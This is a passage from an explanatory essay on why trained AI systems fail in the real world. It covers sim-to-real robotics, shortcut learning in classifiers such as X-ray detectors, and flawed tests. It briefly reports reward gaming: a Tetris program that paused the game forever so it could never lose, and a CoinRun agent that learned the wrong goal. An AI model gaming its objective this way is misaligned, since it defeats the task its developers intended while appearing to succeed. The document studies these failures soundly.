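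The cube policy trained on a total of roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. It succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is weak evidence about the true rate, plausibly anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even a 20% success rate would mean the individual moves were fairly reliable. If every rotation and flip were equally likely to succeed, each would have to work about 96% of the time to give a 20% chance of completing all 43.

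Akkaya and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When they trained it without randomized images, its average orientation error was 3.95° in simulation and 128.83° in reality. Random guesses would be off by 126.5° on average, so the network's skill in simulation was hollow and gave it no useful ability to judge the orientation of a real cube. Training with randomized images raised the error in simulation to 6.52° but cut the error in reality to 7.81°.

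Besides varying the training, the team improved its simulation of the hand by comparing it with recordings of the real one, and found that this helped significantly. They made little effort to calibrate the simulated cube and relied on randomization instead. According to *Physical AI*, simulation-trained policies for walking now routinely transfer without further training on the real robot, while manipulation usually still needs some real data.

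### Why a policy needs memory

Varied training has limits on its own, as an invented example shows. A two-finger gripper has to hold objects that weigh 8 newtons. If each finger presses with force $F$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, friction holds an object when $2\mu F\ge 8$.

| Object | Friction | Force needed to hold it | Force that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough and fragile | 0.8 | 5 N | Above 6 N |
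| Smooth and tough | 0.4 | 10 N | Above 12 N |

No fixed force works for both objects, so if half the simulated objects are of each kind, a policy that always applies the same force succeeds at most half the time, however long it trains. But a policy can start at 5.5 N, which is enough to hold the rough object. The smooth object slips at that force because friction supports only 4.4 N of its weight, and the policy responds by raising the force to 11 N before the object falls.

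The policy also needs a memory of the slip, such as the running summary of past observations in a recurrent network. The smooth object stops sliding at 11 N, so a policy that reacts only to the current slip signal would relax to 5.5 N and lose its grip again. The policy has to try 5.5 N first, because starting at 11 N would crush every fragile object.

Both OpenAI hands used recurrent networks for this reason, and Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the memory served that purpose. In 10,000 simulated runs, the policy took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip of the cube than on later ones, which averaged about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a run, the next flip was slow again and the following ones sped up, although the physics had not changed. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. They also trained a small separate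 network to predict from the memory alone whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a run and over 80% correct later. These tests were all in simulation. On the real hand, the policy seemed to the researchers more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, but they did not measure this.

### Teachers with extra information

Learning from rewards alone can be slow when a policy must learn both how to act and how to infer hidden properties. To speed this up, the drone team trained the camera-based policy to imitate one that was given the drone's exact speed and the position of the gap. Engineers call this teacher-student training. The teacher learns with privileged information, which is available in a simulator but which a real robot cannot observe, such as the exact friction under each foot. The student usually receives a history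 of recent observations to make up for the missing information.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain*, used this method for a four-legged robot that crossed rough ground without cameras. Their student relied on a history of readings from the robot's joints and body. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), one network compresses the privileged facts into a short code that the walking policy receives. Another network learns to estimate the code from recent movements, and its estimate replaces the true code on the real robot. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a view of the terrain ahead. Their student learned to combine this view with readings from the legs, which helps when, for instance, snow hides the solid ground.

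The student has to practise in situations that its own actions lead to. Suppose it copies its teacher wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and a bad step adds at most 1 to its loss. If it learned only from situations that the teacher reached, one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. *Physical AI* gives the classic result that the extra loss over $T$ steps can then grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. If the teacher also labels the situations that the student reaches, the extra loss grows only in proportion to $T$, with a multiplier that depends on how much loss the student incurs while recovering from one wrong action. A simulated teacher can supply such labels easily, but a person finds it hard to say what a robot should have done in a situation that somebody else steered it into.

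The gripper shows a limit of pure imitation. A teacher that is told the friction applies 5.5 N to rough objects and 11 N to smooth ones from the start. Before the first touch, the student can't tell which object it has. If training penalizes the squared difference from the teacher's force, the student does best by applying the average, 8.25 N, which breaks the rough object and drops the smooth one. The teacher never needs to test an object, so the student can't learn testing by imitating it. This is less of a problem in walking, because each step provides some evidence about the ground. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid project that dealt with the mismatch between teacher and student by combining imitation with ordinary rewards. For the gripper, a reward for every object held intact would favour starting with a gentle grip.

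### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues asked how far a policy trained this way can fall short of the best possible policy for the real world. They assume that the real world is one of the simulated worlds, but nobody knows which. They also assume that training finds the policy with the best average return, and that this policy can use its whole history. Finally, they rule out permanent mistakes by assuming that a robot that acts well can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

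Part of their argument is short enough to give here. Let there be $M$ equally likely worlds, and let $g_i(\pi)\ge0$ be the shortfall of policy $\pi$ in world $i$. The randomized policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average return, so it also has the smallest total shortfall. Now suppose that some other policy $\hat\pi$ falls short by at most $C$ in every world. Then, whichever world is real,

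$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i(\pi_{\text{DR}})\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i(\hat\pi)\;\le\;MC$$

To get a guarantee, then, one only has to find a policy $\hat\pi$ that does reasonably well everywhere. If the worlds differ clearly, $\hat\pi$ can try a few revealing actions, rule out the worlds that don't fit, and then act optimally in the one that remains. The shortfall then grows extremely slowly with the number of steps $H$, as a power of $\log H$. If some worlds are nearly alike, identifying the right one may be impossible, and Chen and colleagues prove a weaker bound:

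$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\Big)$$

The shortfall per step still shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. They also prove that, in the worst case, the total shortfall of any policy grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$. Without memory, it can grow in proportion to $H$, as it does for a gripper that keeps applying the same wrong force.

When a setting such as friction can take any value in an interval, there are infinitely many possible worlds. The bound then divides by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and it holds only if the policy performs similarly in similar worlds. This division expresses the wet-floor problem mathematically. If one draw in a thousand resembles reality, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker than $C$.

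Chen and colleagues call the no-permanent-mistakes assumption natural because a robot arm can return to an earlier position. But a robot can't undo crushing an object, and OpenAI's trials ended when the hand dropped the cube. The theorem covers neither case, though a particular policy may still do well in both. The bound is also far too loose to predict results. With 1,000 worlds and 10,000 steps, it exceeds ten million even if $D$ is 1, leaving aside its unspecified constant, while no policy could lose more than 10,000 in that time if rewards are at most 1 per step. The theorem is more useful for explaining why memory and coverage of the real world matter.

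The hardest requirement to meet is that the simulated worlds include the real one. Some engineers use real data to check this. In SimOpt, for example, they run the current policy on the robot, adjust the distribution of simulator settings until the simulated runs resemble the real ones, and train again.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Real recordings can also go directly into training. Co-training fits one policy to both sources by minimizing a weighted sum of its errors, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

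$$L=\alpha L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{real}}$$

*Physical AI* reports several recent experiments of this kind. Maddukuri and colleagues (2025) found that adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38% across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, and that it still helped when they had 400 real demonstrations. Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a camera-guided robot that pushes an object across a table. When real data were scarce, simulated data raised the success rate by a factor of two to seven, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too. Making the simulator's physics more accurate helped more than making its images more realistic.

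Wei and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the best policies could tell simulated inputs from real ones, and that a modest visual difference between the two helped. In a 2026 analysis, Lei and colleagues explain this as a balance between representing the two sources similarly enough for lessons to carry over and differently enough to apply the right physics to each. If a simulated object slides further than a real one after the same push, a policy that cannot tell the simulated table from the real one must compromise between two pushes, as the student gripper does when it settles on 8.25 N.

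Another method uses real data to improve a learned simulator, which then generates more practice. In VLAW (2026), recordings of a robot's attempts were used to refine a video model, and the policy trained on the model's predictions. VLAW reports that success on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and was 11.6% higher than after training directly on the successful attempts among the same recordings.

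### Can substitute data replace real robot data?

In 2016, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, trained a drone to avoid indoor collisions using only randomized simulated images, and it then flew in real rooms. Levine thus helped establish training without real-world data, but in *Sporks of AGI* (2025) he argued that substitute data should not replace data from real robots.

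Engineers can randomize only what they have thought of, which is a strong reason to side with Levine. *Physical AI* gives a hypothetical example of kitchen robots that stall when pulling on certain drawers, although the simulated drawers open easily. The real drawers have a soft-close damper that nobody put in the simulator, so no range of values for the existing settings would have covered the real drawers. A recording from a real robot includes the damper's effects whether or not anyone knows it is there.

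Defenders of simulation can reply that real data are far too scarce. *Physical AI* cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest collections of human-guided robot movements amount to about a year of experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train vision-language models. Simulation produced 780,000 movements for the humanoid model GR00T N1 in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Simulators are also getting easier to build. In a 2026 test, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes and wrote control programs in them. The programs succeeded at ten of 18 tasks in simulation, and at eight of those ten on real robots.

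The 2025 InternData-A1 paper provides the most direct evidence for the defenders. It presents a set of 630,000 simulated movements and uses that data alone to pretrain a model with the same design as π0, a robot model from a company that Levine co-founded. The resulting model matched the official π0, which was pretrained mostly on real robot data, on simulated and real tasks, including long ones that require dexterity. Because pretraining is only the broad first stage of training, the result does not show that simulated data could replace real data in later stages.

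Which side is right therefore depends a good deal on the task. *Physical AI* finds that simulated data work best where success depends mainly on geometry, as in grasping a rigid object and placing it elsewhere. Where success depends on how things slip, bend or jam, the data are only as good as the simulator's calibration, which requires real measurements. The co-training results fit this view, since simulated data helped a lot but did not remove the need for more real data. Claims of "zero-shot" transfer can also mislead. The term usually means that the policy had no further training on the real robot, but engineers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters or to choose which version of the policy to deploy.

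### Learning after deployment

A policy with memory adapts during a run, but its network does not change. When the run ends and the memory resets, the policy must estimate the friction again, and it can never learn a response that training did not prepare. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to freezing the network. They argue that a deployed system should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and its environment is too complex for it to have learned the best policy beforehand. The simulation-to-reality gap is one of their main examples. They say domain randomization and system identification both assume that engineers can close the gap before deployment, while real robots wear out and meet new situations afterwards.

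Results from the OpenAI hand give this some support. The 2018 policy had a memory and had trained in varied simulations, yet it did much worse after the hardware changed. This evidence isn't decisive, because wider randomization later produced a better policy whose network was also fixed during use. But the team still had to train that policy for the new hardware, and Behdin and colleagues want to end this repeated retraining.

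The two successful cases come from software and logistics. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type, handles over 400 million requests a day and updates its policy about every two hours based on users' reactions. It came to make 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers to riders learn from completed trips and reported more than $30 million in additional annual revenue.

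In both cases feedback is plentiful and a single mistake does little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, but a robot that experiments with its grip may break the object or hurt someone. Even at Lyft, engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive trials before the full launch. A robot may also lack a trustworthy reward signal. Cursor automatically records whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, but a household robot needs some way to detect that the cup it just put away is cracked.

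## The view that the system learned the wrong rule

In the early 1900s, a German horse named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums and questions about the calendar, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose book *Clever Hans* describes the case, then tested the horse with and without blinders. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping when they relaxed.

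Von Osten trained Hans with real questions, not in a poor simulator, and the horse still learned the wrong rule. Many researchers explain hollow skills in AI the same way. Training rewards any rule that scores well, and an unintended rule is often easier to learn than the intended one. A more accurate simulator does not help if the unintended rule scores well there too.

### Several rules can pass the same test

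In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a "shortcut" as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. To illustrate, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing useful about their shape.

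At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Neither the training data nor a standard test favors the shape rule. Engineers usually split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any coincidence in the collection appears in both. A system that had only memorized the training pictures would fail such a test, but one that had learned a shortcut would pass. Ruling out any of these rules requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, such as stars and moons of random sizes.

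Systems that learn by acting also find shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead paused the game so that it could never lose. They also suggest that the reality gap in robotics can be seen as a form of shortcut learning. On that reading, policies that exploit a simulator's errors fit this view as well as they fit the view that the simulator is at fault.

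### Why a hospital's own test favors its tag

In an invented example, a hospital wants a network to detect a disease that half of its patients have. Sicker patients usually go to a ward whose X-ray machine prints a small tag on the image, so the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of the hospital's images. At other hospitals, the tag is unrelated to the disease and matches the diagnosis 50% of the time. A visible lung lesion matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at every hospital.

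| Rule | Accuracy at the same hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the tag | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the lesion | 90% | 90% |
| Best combination of both for the first hospital | 95% | 50% |

A test on new images from the same hospital ranks the lesion rule last, although it is the only rule worth deploying elsewhere. Collecting more of those images makes this wrong ranking more certain. If the tag and the lesion err independently, the lesion rule would come out ahead by luck about 7% of the time with 100 test images and practically never with 10,000. It ranks first reliably only if more than one in nine test images comes from elsewhere.

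The last row of the table may seem surprising, since a network that uses both clues ought to do better than one that uses the tag alone. The best way to combine independent clues is to add their log-odds, which measure the strength of the evidence each provides:

$$\text{tag: }\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx2.94\qquad\text{lesion: }\log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx2.20$$

When the tag and the lesion disagree, the network's answer always matches the tag, because the tag has more weight. The lesion affects only the network's confidence, which is 99% when the two clues agree and 68% when they don't. At another hospital, such a network would be right half the time, with an average confidence of about 84%.

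### Equal scores, different rules

The network learns the tag rule because that rule scores better at the first hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because the best-scoring rule is the wrong one. They were more concerned with ties. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different rules with about equally good test scores. If the tag and the lesion each matched the diagnosis 90% of the time, for example, the test could not distinguish the two rules, and chance events in training might determine which one the network learned.

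To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the network's initial settings. They tested all 50 on ordinary photos, on distorted versions of those photos, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. These copies all started from one pretrained version and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

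| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The evidence of underspecification is the spread in scores, not the low averages, since pixelating a photo removes information and some loss of accuracy is inevitable. The 50 ResNet-50 copies were nearly indistinguishable on ordinary photos, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's score on ordinary photos gave little indication of its score on distorted ones, so an engineer could not have used the standard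 test to pick the most robust copy.

The team found something similar in a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions that differed only in their random starting point performed similarly on the cameras used in training, but their performance varied significantly more on a new type of camera. For two of the versions, the relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same on every familiar camera but clearly differed between them on the new one.

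These experiments show that the standard test leaves important behavior to chance, but not that a different seed would have produced a good rule. If the bell-curve assumption holds, even the luckiest ResNet-50 copy would have recognized only about a quarter of the pixelated photos. The seed affected how badly the network failed, but none seems to have prevented the failure. BiT did much better on every distortion, so a larger model and more training data helped far more than a lucky seed would have.

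### Why training favors simple rules

When several rules fit the training data, a network is more likely to learn some than others. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the network in the direction that most reduces the error. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple rules first, which is known as simplicity bias. It appears even in a tiny network with two inputs.

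Let $y$ be $+1$ for a sick patient and $-1$ for a healthy one, and suppose that in training the tag and the lesion both match the diagnosis perfectly. The tag is bright, so its input is $x_1=10y$. The lesion is faint, so its input is $x_2=y$. The network computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and reports disease if the score is positive. With the usual error measure for classifiers, cross-entropy, each training step on one image changes the two weights by

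$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,(1-p)\,y\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $p$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the correct answer. Both weights start at zero. Every step adds ten times as much to the tag's weight as to the lesion's, and the tag's input is ten times stronger as well, so the tag contributes 100 times as much to the score. If the two disagree at another hospital, the network follows the tag, even though the lesion was just as reliable in training.

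The factor $1-p$ preserves the imbalance. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 by the time the network assigns 99% probability to the right answer, so learning slows to a fiftieth of its original speed. The lesion's weight stays small because the network has almost no error left to correct. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

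In a deep network, brightness is only one of the things that make a pattern easy to learn. The fully connected network in the star example could learn positions easily, but a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, could not have taken that shortcut. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the training data, the error measure and the step size matter too, and researchers understand the combined effect only in simple cases. Simplicity bias can also help, because a network that preferred complicated rules might just memorize its training images. The bias causes trouble when the simplest pattern in the data is a coincidence.

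### Photographs and X-rays

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real counterpart of the hospital tag in a widely used collection of 9,963 photos. The paper uses heatmaps, which divide a classifier's output score among the parts of the image that produced it. One classifier, built with an older method than neural networks, recognized horses very accurately, but its heatmaps centered on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. Removing the tag considerably lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

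Some critics of Pfungst have objected that he never faked the cues to make Hans give wrong answers. The Ferrari test did this with the classifier. A neural network trained on the same photos ignored the tag but used another shortcut, recognizing airplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the photos square. The researchers overlooked this when they inspected heatmaps one at a time and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps across the whole collection.

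*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two institutions together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

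The network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either hospital it was trained on. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its higher AUC on the pooled images came largely from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, made only 14 mistakes in 30,450 images.

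Zech and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
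| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on data from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do on the Indiana data. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. Still, this is stronger evidence than a single drop in accuracy, because the researchers varied the strength of the shortcut and changed little else.

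The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt several published detectors whose developers had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. In the main example, the positives came from scientific articles and websites and the negatives from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The rebuilt networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Swapping the small left/right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions towards the diagnosis each marker usually accompanied, and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

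A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

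### Sentences, coins and robots

Language models also learned shortcuts like the hospital tag. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. The researchers therefore wrote pairs where it does not. For example, "the nurse was called by the patient" does not imply "the nurse called the patient". Models that did well on the standard test, including Google's BERT, mostly accepted such inferences. D'Amour and colleagues later found that language models differing only in their random seed could vary substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts.

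An agent can also learn the wrong goal while keeping its abilities. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped competently but often passed the coin and went to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training. The agent made this mistake less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels.

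The agent's ability to get through a level carried over to new levels, so it was not hollow. The agent failed in choosing where to go. This case needs a different diagnosis from that of a robot that falls on a slippery floor, because practising movement in better simulated physics would not have taught the agent to look for the coin.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can fail in the same way. If every training recording of a robot stacking cups happens to show a red tablecloth, the policy can respond to the tablecloth and ignore the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this in terms of the task $T$ named in the instruction, the visual information $U$ needed to do it, an irrelevant cue $Z$ and the action $A$:

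$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A\mid U,T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A\mid U,Z)$$

Each task comes with its own cue in training, so a policy that follows the instruction and one that follows the cue both score well there. To tell them apart, the study pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another.

Recent models that read both images and text also take shortcuts. *Chimera* (2025) tested how such models, including Alibaba's Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions about diagrams. The models could often answer from facts memorized in earlier training, or from patterns in the wording, without properly reading the diagram. These shortcuts appeared across model sizes and tended to be more pronounced in the larger models. *PragMatch* (2026) reports a finding by Chi and colleagues that models did better than chance on diagram questions even without the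 image. For example, a model that knows what foxes eat can answer a question about a food web correctly without reading the diagram, but it will be wrong if the diagram shows an unusual ecosystem.

So making a model larger does not remove every shortcut, though it may replace one kind with another. A large model has stored enough facts to answer without the picture, which a small model may have to use. Language agents also pick up shortcuts in their training environments, a related problem that depends on how varied those environments are.

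### What countermeasures have achieved

The easiest countermeasure is to remove the coincidence from the training data. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on X-rays from those hospitals and from Indiana. But its score on the training hospitals' X-rays was 0.739, compared with 0.899 for the most unbalanced training set, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the better network. Developers can also cover the tag if someone has noticed it, but that would not have been enough for the X-rays. Technicians had placed a metal token in the corner of many images. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, however, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the image as coming from the NIH.

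Worst-group training changes the objective by sorting the training images into groups and minimizing the highest error rate among them. Out of 1,000 patients at the invented hospital, 475 are sick and have the tag, 475 are healthy and lack it, 25 are sick and lack it, and 25 are healthy but have it. The tag rule is right for everyone in the two large groups and wrong for everyone in the two small ones, so its worst-group error is 100%. The lesion rule's worst-group error is 10% if it is equally accurate in every group. Worst-group training therefore favors the lesion rule, whereas ordinary training minimizes average error and favors the tag rule, which has an average error of 5% compared with the lesion rule's 10%.

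*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the method requires labels identifying which images each shortcut affects. To create those labels, someone must already have found the tag. A large network might also memorize the 25 exceptions in each small group and follow the tag in all other cases.

Invariant training tries to find the shortcut without such labels. It compares several environments, such as hospitals, and penalizes rules that work in some but not in others. Arjovsky and colleagues' version, invariant risk minimization, trains a predictor $f$ by minimizing

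$$\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot f)\big\|^2_{w=1}\Big]$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the predictor's average error in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The second term asks whether multiplying every score by some number $w$ other than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. A network that follows the tag should be very confident at the first hospital, with log-odds of 2.94, and have no confidence at all at a second hospital where the tag means nothing. No single scale is right for both, so the network pays a penalty. Log-odds of 2.20 for the lesion are right at both, so the lesion rule pays none.

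This works only if the environments differ in how the tag is used. If both hospitals put the tag on the same kinds of patient, the method cannot distinguish the tag from the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues note that in the COVID-19 data, where every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, training a network to ignore the source would also make it ignore the diagnosis. Worst-group training would also fail on these data because they contain no exceptions to learn from.

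*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives a more general reason for caution. The paper compared specialized methods on collections that mix different kinds of images, such as photos and sketches, and tested each method on a kind it had not trained on. With equally careful tuning, ordinary training on the pooled images did about as well as the specialized methods. The paper also stresses that a method is incomplete without a way of choosing its settings. An engineer who chooses settings by their scores on images from the training hospitals can end up with a system that relies on the tag, even if the training method was meant to prevent that.

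Specialized methods look better on tests that researchers build around a known shortcut. In one such test, Waterbirds, most training images show birds against backgrounds that match their habitat, while the hardest test images show them against backgrounds that conflict with it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding an image classifier with language clearly improves its results on this test and shifts its heatmaps from the background to the bird. These results do not contradict Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, because a method can remove a strong, planted shortcut and still do little about the many weaker ones in ordinary data.

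### People use shortcuts too

One reply is that this also happens in animals and people. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint, and a student who gets good grades by memorizing a chapter he does not understand. Pfungst took the part of Hans in his own laboratory, asking people to think of a number and tapping until he saw a slight jerk of the head.

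Using background information can also be rational. A doctor at a hospital where a third of chest X-rays show pneumonia should suspect it more readily than one at a hospital where 1% do. In that respect, the network's use of the hospital as evidence was statistically sound.

The difference appears when the shortcut is removed. Pfungst, unlike Hans, could still do arithmetic with his eyes shut. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognize an object faster in its usual surroundings, but are much less affected than networks when those surroundings are missing. The doctor who moves to Indiana can look up the local pneumonia rate and keep reading the lungs, while a network with fixed settings keeps applying what it learned about the old hospitals. The reply does show that a system that uses a shortcut may also have the intended skill.

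### What a drop in accuracy proves

Performance can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The new images may be blurrier, the cases milder, or the labels less reliable. At Mount Sinai, for example, an image was labeled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Differences like these can also make a system do better at a new hospital than at the old one. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 detector whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients or the disease may have changed, and we can't tell from the drop alone whether the network had learned a shortcut.

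DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. They tried simpler networks, in case complex ones were especially prone to learning coincidences. They also suspected that some patients in the outside data had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, so they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs. The drop remained in both tests. Together with the marker swap, these results make a good case that shortcuts caused much of the drop.

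Crossed cues allow an even more direct check. *When Listening Becomes Easier* measures how often a robot attempts the task that goes with the cue when the instruction names a different one, and calls this the shortcut rate. Suppose two robots each succeed in 40% of the crossed trials, but the first attempts the cue's task in 55% of them and the second in 5%. The first has mostly learned to follow the cue, while the second usually fails for some other reason, so they need different repairs despite having the same success rate.

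Good performance at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and position from X-rays in both of their data sets, so a detector that relied on such clues could pass an outside test without recognizing the disease. Zech and colleagues mention a more dangerous clue, the tube that doctors insert into the chest to treat a collapsed lung, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that relied on the tube could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss emergency patients who don't have the tube yet.

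## The view that the test is at fault

Von Osten's questions were a poor test of arithmetic, because a horse that watched people could score as well as a horse that could add. Some researchers make the same complaint about tests of AI. They think many apparent skills, and many apparent gaps between training and use, come from the method of measurement. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict the answers on benchmarks for language models. A bad test can also hide a skill that a system has.

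### What a system can do and what it does

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do under particular conditions. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks the competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make this distinction before they draw conclusions from a machine's mistakes, as psychologists do with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, apparently surprised. They seem to know about gravity but lack control of their hands.

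Firestone's main examples are image classifiers. People were astonished that changes to a photo too small for them to see could make a network call a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled the networks. The altered cats also looked doglike to people, at least at a glance. In other experiments, people recognized objects in small cropped patches down to a critical size and then failed abruptly, while networks got worse gradually. The difference seemed deep, but other researchers noticed that the patches came from experiments on people. When the patches were chosen for the networks, the networks failed abruptly too.

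### What a score is evidence for

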